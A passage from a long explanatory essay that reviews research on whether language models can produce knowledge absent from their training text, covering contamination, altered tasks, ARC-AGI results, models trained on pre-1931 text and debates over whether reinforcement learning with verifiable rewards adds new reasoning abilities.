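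Kalai and Vempala say that such errors are not inevitable. Their argument does not apply to facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger, or to facts that the text repeats, such as the titles of well-known books. A model could also avoid these errors by being poorly calibrated. For example, it could write only statements it had already read, but then it would never write anything new. Post-training also seems to reduce errors while worsening calibration, though to a lesser degree. OpenAI reported that after reinforcement learning GPT-4 made fewer such errors but was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam.

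The formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports experiments in which the strength of the relationship varied widely with the model's type and size and with the data. The result also depends on the assumption that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that under a weaker assumption the bound no longer rules anything out once the training text is large enough.

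### Discoveries and errors together

If all unseen statements really were equally likely to be true, a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, define a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data, and they show that the original assumptions leave practically no room for one. In science, however, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true. Among the model's statements from this frontier, the expected number of discoveries for each error must lie between

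α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β)

If every candidate has a one-in-five chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for every four errors. Facts that occur only once in the training data lead a calibrated model to give more probability to statements it has not seen, which should make both discoveries and errors more common.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training two openly released models on materials from a November 2024 copy of a scientific database. They then gave the models desired properties and some information about structure, and had them predict the chemical formulas of materials that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. Between training runs, they kept the number of examples the same but varied the share whose combination of elements occurred only once. The models found more of the later materials when this share was higher. The same was true when the models had to predict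 small changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given biological activity.

The result also appeared when the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed, so a greater variety of elements does not explain it. Training a model on the same examples three or five times worsened its calibration, and the result disappeared. In a separate test on materials withheld from the 2024 copy, discoveries and errors increased together, as the theory predicts.

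These experiments do not isolate imitation as cleanly as ChessFormer does, because both models had already been through post-training. A discovery also counted only if it exactly matched an entry that people had already added to the database or measured in a laboratory. The models therefore found things that were missing from their training data but that people had already found. In some tests, the models had 16 attempts at each answer and needed only one match. A chemist who did not know the answer would still have to work out which of the 16 was right.

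## How models perform on problems unlike their training text

Uzunoglu and colleagues could be sure that their models' training text did not cover the newer materials, but outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on. A correct answer may be one the model worked out (generalization) or one that appeared in its training text (recall). Researchers call a test contaminated if the training text includes its questions or answers, and contamination can make a model look more capable than it is.

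The simplest precaution is to test models on problems written after their training text ends. In March 2023, the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 ten easy problems from the programming site Codeforces from before the model's 2021 cutoff, and ten newer ones. It solved all ten old problems and none of the new ones.

Models got much better at new olympiad problems during 2025. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested leading models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release that March. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. In July, reward-trained models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. But a new problem may closely resemble an old one, so researchers also test for recall in other ways.

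### Altered versions of familiar tasks

One way to test models on unfamiliar problems is to change a familiar task so that it is much rarer but no harder. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did this with shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A shift cipher moves each letter forward by a fixed number of places, so a shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints from readers who don't want them. They rarely use a shift of 12, although the rule is just as simple. As *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains, ciphers let researchers vary a task's difficulty separately from how often it appears online. The hidden message can also be any text, likely or unlikely.

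GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The procedure is the same in both cases, so a program that followed it would do equally well on both. When GPT-4 wrote out the steps, its accuracy improved but still ranged from 26% to 70%, depending on how likely the answer was. McCoy's group then tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and found that its accuracy ranged from 47% to 92%. Reasoning made o1 much better than its predecessors, but o1 was still worse at producing unlikely text than likely text.

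For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though the strongest barely dropped. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered accuracy more, by 17.5% for o1-preview and by as much as 65% for the weakest model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

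Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. Another explanation is that the models had learned from school problems to expect every number to matter. Some children would probably make the same mistake, but the researchers did not test people.

School arithmetic is now too easy to separate the leading models, and a model that can run code can decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python. Small models, however, still depend on familiar wording. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. They selected scenes that would have made sense before 1800, then had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of the period, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model,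 fell from 66% to 54% on the rewritten scenes. Their own model, TypewriterLM, trained only on text from 1700 to 1913, rose from 36% to 40%. This suggests that the rewriting did not simply make the questions harder, since that should have lowered both scores.

### The dispute over long puzzles

A second Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, started a much larger argument. The researchers tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

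Accuracy fell to zero on puzzles beyond a certain length. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that needed 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that longer river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make this another case of a model doing better on problems that are more common in its training text.

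Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as co-author. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving impossible puzzles. He also argued that the largest Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could write, and that models did well when asked for a program that would print the moves. Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

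The limit on length explains only some of the failures. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens each would take about 330,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 available. A solution for 8 discs has 255 moves and would easily fit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models still struggled at around 8 discs. On solvable river crossings, however, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

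Small slips could account for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes 255 moves without a mistake 77% of the time, and 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. This would also explain why knowing the algorithm didn't help, though not why the models wrote less. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested a way to correct slips in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their software prompted a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. It solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the test measured how reliably the system carried it out, not whether a model could find it.

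### How much models store

Researchers can also look for the source of an answer in the training data, as Laura Ruis and colleagues did in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, using 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each answer, they estimated how much each of 5 million pre-training documents had raised or lowered the model's probability of giving it.

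For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time and the answer to a mathematical question 7% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 37% and zero. The documents most influential for mathematical questions tended to explain a method, for instance with a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents influenced answers to many questions of the same type.

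The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so some answers may have been in the rest. Still, the difference between the two kinds of question is hard to explain if the model looks everything up. It fits a weaker version of the claim about data, in which a model can apply methods to new numbers but gets the methods from people.

In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues measured the storage capacity of small language models by training them on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. When the researchers trained models on more real text than they could store, the models memorized less of each passage and began to generalize.

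A model with 13 billion weights could hold about 47 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight. If it trained on 260 billion tokens, that is an average of 0.18 bits per token, far too little to keep a copy of the text. But a model can store some texts much more fully than others. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, presumably because so many websites quote it.

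Models seem to retain much less of obscure books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, took passages from 16 little-known books, most of them a century or more old, and removed names that no reader could have guessed. They asked four models, including GPT-5.4, to fill in 60 such gaps, and none of the 240 answers was right. The models may never have been trained on these books, but either way they did not recall the names. If a text is rare enough, a correct answer about it is unlikely to come from memory.

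### Similar answers to open questions

Models can depend on familiar text in a different way when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The researchers repeated this with other open-ended requests and scored the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8, even with settings meant to produce variety. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82.

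Newer models also have recognizable writing habits. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models available in January 2026 to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing. They compared the texts using software that tests whether two texts have the same author. For most models, the imitations resembled each other more than they resembled the reviewers' writing. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to the reviewers' styles, but largely by copying their sentences.

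These findings show what models tend to write, which can differ from what they are able to write. A model that usually compares time to a river may produce something else if the user rules rivers out. The sameness still matters for discovery, because Sutton's account of discovery begins with a variety of options, and ten models that all propose the same hypothesis are little better than one. Neither study isolates the cause, which could be shared web text, preference training, or training on each other's outputs.

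### Puzzles with invented rules

The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI tests in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something it could not have read. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to find the rule, for example that every shape with a hole turns blue, and apply it to a new grid. This takes basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry, but no vocabulary or facts about the world. The designers keep the test puzzles off the internet.

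Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with puzzles that ordinary people could solve. Language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and reasoning models scored in the low single digits. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

The test puzzles are secret, but developers can train on similar ones. OpenAI trained an early version of its o3 model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 3 Deep Think received ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of colours, yet its reasoning used the colours that ARC's designers assign to those digits. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the model had trained on ARC data.

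Such practice teaches the model the format and the sorts of rule that designers tend to invent, but not the answers, because the secret puzzles have different rules. A high score after practice is therefore good evidence that a model can work out new rules of a familiar kind, but weaker evidence that it can handle a new kind of problem.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. Using more actions lowers the score, which penalizes trying everything. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people were able to solve every game. At launch no leading model scored above 1%, but by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%.

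GPT-6 Astra raised the best score again in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the same weights, each with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The rows show how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
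| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes down, and the rest of its reasoning is lost between requests. Astra must work out again any conclusion it didn't note, such as which button turns a wheel. The Provider Adapter harness keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same reasoning level, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

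The adapter preserves Astra's own work and adds no information about the games, so it doesn't make it more likely that the score came from recall. People also remember their recent thoughts, so the adapter is in one way the closer comparison with human players. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that Sol also did far better when it could keep its reasoning.

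With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. As it played, Astra made up a compact algebra and used it to write down the rules of each game. The games were not in its training text, so this is evidence against the view that a language model can only retrieve what people wrote.

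The result comes from a model trained with rewards, not one trained only to imitate text, and ARC Prize warns that these games are narrow. Unlike the problems a scientist faces, the games are guaranteed to be deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and to have a fixed goal.

### Models that have read only old text

The most direct way to rule out recall is to train a model only on text from before a certain date and ask it about something people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on everything written up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

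Several teams have trained models only on text from before an early cutoff date. The largest described so far is Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other text from before 1931. They also trained a model with the same design on web pages, so that differences between the two would come from the text.

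Talkie's training text ends in 1930, before modern programming existed. The researchers gave Talkie and some smaller models with the same cutoff a few examples of Python, a language invented decades later, then had them write new programs, with 100 attempts at each. They did far worse than models trained on the web, but larger models did better than smaller ones. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best of them, the model was given code that moves letters forward by five places and wrote the code to decode the result by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This small edit required treating decoding as the reverse of encoding.

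The twin also did better than Talkie on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scanning may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. On questions that Underwood and colleagues took from books of 1831 to 1930, Talkie chose the right words to fill a blank 39.5% of the time, against 18.2% for the twin.

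The closest attempt at Hassabis's proposal is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of experimental findings, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, but didn't develop it. Most of the other answers failed, often because they imitated the language of old physics without connecting the facts.

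Hla also gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, the kind of starting point that Zahavy thinks language models cannot invent. A 1911 cutoff has a similar problem, because by then Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict that gravity bends light. Hla has trained another model, *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends early enough to test Zahavy's claim.

A model can also predict well without finding the law behind its data. 张 describes how Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but the researchers found that it in effect used a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This model was not trained on human text, so the failure is not limited to language models.

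### Later text in old collections

Passing Hassabis's test would mean little if the model's training text discussed relativity, and text written after the cutoff date is hard to keep out. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter.

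Post-training can also add modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge Talkie's replies and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shaped Talkie's behaviour. Luo and colleagues avoided much of the problem by building their model's example replies almost entirely from words in old documents. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he trained a stricter version without it.

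Researchers usually check a cutoff by measuring surprise, meaning how improbable descriptions of events from different years are to a model. Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff in both Talkie and TypewriterLM, but this can happen for other reasons. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports that surprise also rose by 9% after 1840 for a model whose training collection contained the book used as the test.

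Asking a model directly about later events is not a much safer way to check for leaks. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about 1,168 events from after 1913, and it gave the right year and correct details for about one of them. But it did the same for only 6.2% of the events from before 1913, many of which its books must have described. If it can state one in 16 of the events described in its training text, one leak in its answers suggests that roughly 16 later events are described there. A single leaked textbook chapter could be enough to invalidate the relativity test.

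Failure in the test would be hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that can write only one-line programs is weak evidence of what a current system could do with the same books. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens. Nobody can write more text from before 1911, so a stronger model would have to learn more from each page, or train on problems and simulations that contain no later physics.

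## Whether trial and reward add abilities that the text did not supply

A model with little text to learn from can still learn by attempting problems and getting rewards for success. Because a reward doesn't depend on what anyone has written, it might give a model abilities that its text did not supply. But it might only make the model reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. Researchers have argued about this since 2025. Most of their experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier, such as a unit test, checks whether each attempt succeeded.

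### How the training works

Many researchers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, often eight, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training code compares each reward with the group's average.
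4. The code adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage. For answer i, with reward rᵢ, it is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces any false starts in an answer that ended well.

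If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards don't change the model. The same is true if all eight are right, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, which are most likely on problems it solves half the time.

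This makes it hard to learn from problems that the model almost never solves. To find out whether a model can solve such problems at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts (its pass@1) has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). By coincidence, the chance that eight attempts all fail is also about 92%, since 0.99⁸ is 0.92.

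| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 256 attempts | Chance that a group of eight all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 40% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | 66% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 43% |

Training can return to a problem many times. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has an 80% chance of solving the problem at least once in 20 groups of eight attempts, provided its success rate doesn't fall in the meantime.

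### Many attempts at the same problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, to reward-trained versions of the same models. The six sets of problems ranged from school arithmetic to AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. They also tested coding and questions about images, using starting models that had already had some post-training.

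The reward-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, with 128 attempts per problem, the base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its reward-trained version.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems. The more they trained it, the better it did with one attempt and the worse with 256:

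| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning the base model already produced, and less likely to try others. On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to answers written by the trained model, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

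The pattern is less regular than they suggest. They compared six training methods, and with 256 attempts per problem, all six produced models that did slightly better than the base model on MATH500, a set of easier problems, while three of the six did so on the 821 harder problems. A trained coding model also solved one problem that its starting model had failed. It is safer to say that a few hundred steps of training more than doubled the share of problems solved in one attempt but barely changed the share solved within 256 attempts.

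Whether a solution is beyond a base model is also a matter of degree. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any model would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues accept this but point out that their base models succeeded within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

Even if rewards could never take a model beyond its base model, the model would not necessarily be limited to people's abilities. ChessFormer had no reward training and still outplayed everyone it had learned from. So unless the base model is limited by its text, the result of Yue and colleagues does not support the claim that models are limited by theirs.

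### Lucky answers and reliable ones

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts gets the same pass@256 score as one that solves it every time. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that with so many attempts the measure partly reflects luck. In their example, a set of probability problems has only 30 different answers, so a program that picked among them at random would almost certainly find the right one within 256 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems in 256 attempts.

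Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems in school arithmetic and, leaving out one unclear case, to five of six from AIME 2024. The results in coding were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by chance.

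However, mistakes in such reasoning are easy to overlook. Yue and colleagues print two answers as examples of correct reasoning, and one of them, about the possessions of 900 people in a town, contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, so the model reaches the right answer, 73.

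Dragoi and colleagues suggest counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of attempts succeed. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training, on five types of problem from *OMEGA* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems generated by programs. The test problems were of different kinds from those used in reward training. KL-Cov is a training method designed to keep a model's answers varied.

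| Model | Problems solved in at least 20% of attempts | Problems solved in at least 80% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Reward training greatly increased the number of problems that the model could solve reliably. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the answers. A programmer with good tests can run a model 256 times and keep the program that passes, so a success rate of 1% may be enough. Someone who asks for medical advice can't tell which of 256 answers is right. For that person, a model whose success rate rises from 1% to 80% has gained a useful ability, even if the base model could occasionally write the same answer.

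### How training can lose rare solutions

Training can make a problem harder for a model to solve, even though a group of failed attempts doesn't teach the model anything false. Zhou (2026) offers an explanation in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so while it keeps failing at a hard problem, successes on easier ones change those weights and make its answers less varied. The rare solution to the hard problem may become so unlikely that it never appears in a group of attempts, and then training can't reinforce it.

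This would explain a result from Yue and colleagues. They raised the temperature of a reward-trained model until its answers were as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both were given many attempts. A higher temperature makes answers more varied in general, but it may do little to increase the chance of a particular solution that training has made extremely unlikely.

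Zhou predicts that most losses will be on problems that the base model rarely solves. He reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B that agrees with this, and says that most of the losses disappeared when training kept the model close to its base version on such problems. But his numbers need independent checking. He counts an average of 654 lost problems of this kind but only 201 of all kinds. Also, for one of his newly trained models, the scores with one attempt and with 256 attempts are identical to those Yue and colleagues had already published. His explanation is plausible because of how GRPO works, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

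### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that other researchers stop training too early, often after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new ways of reasoning. They trained for longer and reported that their model found new kinds of solutions.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile this with the opposite findings in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. They calculate how training changes the score that a model gives to a token before softmax. If the token has probability p and advantage A, the expected change is

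learning rate × p × [(1 − p) × A − S]

where S is the sum, over all the other tokens, of each one's probability times its advantage. Because of the factor p, the scores of rare tokens barely change at first, even if those tokens would lead to better answers.

They illustrate this with a model choosing among three options: a good one and a worthless one, which it samples often at first, and a better one, which it rarely samples. Early training mostly makes the good option more likely and the worthless one less likely. Once the model picks the good option almost every time, the average reward is close to that option's reward. If the model then samples the better option, the reward is above average, so training makes that option more likely. Training would therefore narrow the model's range if it stopped early, but could widen it if it continued.

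The example depends on the rare option earning a larger reward. A verifier that only marks answers as right or wrong gives an ordinary correct solution and a brilliant one the same reward. Yao and colleagues reply that another factor in the training formula creates small differences between correct answers, but this factor doesn't measure which solution is better. Their account is more convincing for tasks with graded rewards, such as making a program run faster.

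Researchers also tested a version of GRPO that learns only from answers with below-average rewards. It makes those answers less likely, which spreads probability over everything else the model might write. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the starting model and the one trained with ordinary GRPO each solved 14 in 256 attempts, while the new version solved 20. Some of these gains may come from lucky guesses, because the new version's answers were more varied than the starting model's. On AIME 2024, even ordinary GRPO raised the number solved from 20 to 22, so reward training doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve.

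### Combining skills

Practice could also create a new ability by making a model more reliable at skills it already has. Suppose a task has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would complete the task about six times in a million attempts, so in a test with 256 attempts it would almost certainly fail every time. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete all ten steps about 60% of the time.

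Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine functions it had learned separately, which they consider a new skill. In their test, a model predicts what one function will do to a string of text, and then what several functions will do in succession. For example, if g moves each letter forward by one and f reverses the order, then g turns "cat" into "dbu" and f turns that into "ubd".

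Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report a similar result in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, using Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 24, a player could write (5 + 7) × 2. After reward training, a model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on, using arrangements of operations that it had not seen in training. It still had trouble with some arrangements in which most of the operations were on one side of the expression.

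In other experiments, rewards worked only if the model had first seen examples of skills being combined. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could already do each part of a chained arithmetic problem. Reward training taught it to solve problems with three to five parts if its earlier training included examples with two, but otherwise brought no improvement. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained only with rewards solved less than 3% of string problems with four functions. A warm-up on worked examples of combined functions raised this to about 40%, and reward training then raised it to about 50%.

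These results fit the fact that rewards teach a model nothing when every attempt in a group fails. A model can learn to combine skills if some of its attempts succeed by chance. If almost none do, it needs examples or easier problems before rewards can help. The choice of practice problems also matters. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports gains from linking pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After this practice, a model with 30 billion weights scored 78% on chains of three problems, compared with 58% after practice on single problems.

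Inventing a different kind of solution seems to be much harder. Models in *OMEGA* improved at the skills they practised but mostly failed at problems that required combining two of them, and they scored close to zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models writing programs that simulate motion did learn to combine skills, perhaps because parts of a program fit together more mechanically than steps of a mathematical argument. But they too stayed near zero on simulations that required a new kind of solution. In these experiments, rewards extended methods the models already had and rarely, if ever, produced new ones.

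### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can teach a model to solve problems on which its own attempts always fail. This is possible because a worked solution provides a target for every token, whereas a verifier only marks a whole attempt right or wrong.

Yue and colleagues compared two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One was trained with rewards, and the other was distilled, meaning it learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, but that the reward-training methods they tested cannot.

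Distillation gave the student model new abilities, but this result can't show where those abilities first came from. DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards, so R1 may have learned some of them through trial and error. Or R1 may already have had them after pre-training, since a larger model can learn more from its text.

Cai and colleagues combined distillation with rewards. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem in a training set and selected problems that it had solved rarely or not at all. A teacher model, which they do not name, wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these. The researchers trained the model on the solutions, continued with GRPO, and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models and three sets of test problems, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points from the starting models, whereas it fell by half a point with ordinary RLVR.

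The starting models had failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The newly trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. Some changes in both directions must be due to chance, because a model with a success rate of 0.2% will solve a problem within 256 attempts only 40% of the time. But chance alone would probably not produce so many more gains than losses.

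The gains may have come from the teacher. The models can't have learned the answers to hundreds of test problems from so few worked solutions, but they could have learned good habits, because the researchers had asked the teacher to check its work halfway through and to consider another method. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the teacher's solutions alone, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the solutions from that of the rewards.

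Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. A model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 17% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, compared with 40% for the older Qwen2.5-7B. One possible reason is that the test cut off long answers. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish before the cutoff. In the same study, ordinary RLVR without a teacher raised the share of AIME 2025 problems that Qwen3-8B solved in 256 attempts from 12% to 37%, slightly above its score after the teacher's help.

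### What self-play achieved in games

The best evidence that trial and reward can go beyond human knowledge comes from board games. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. It had first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In the second game, it played a famous move, the 37th, that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

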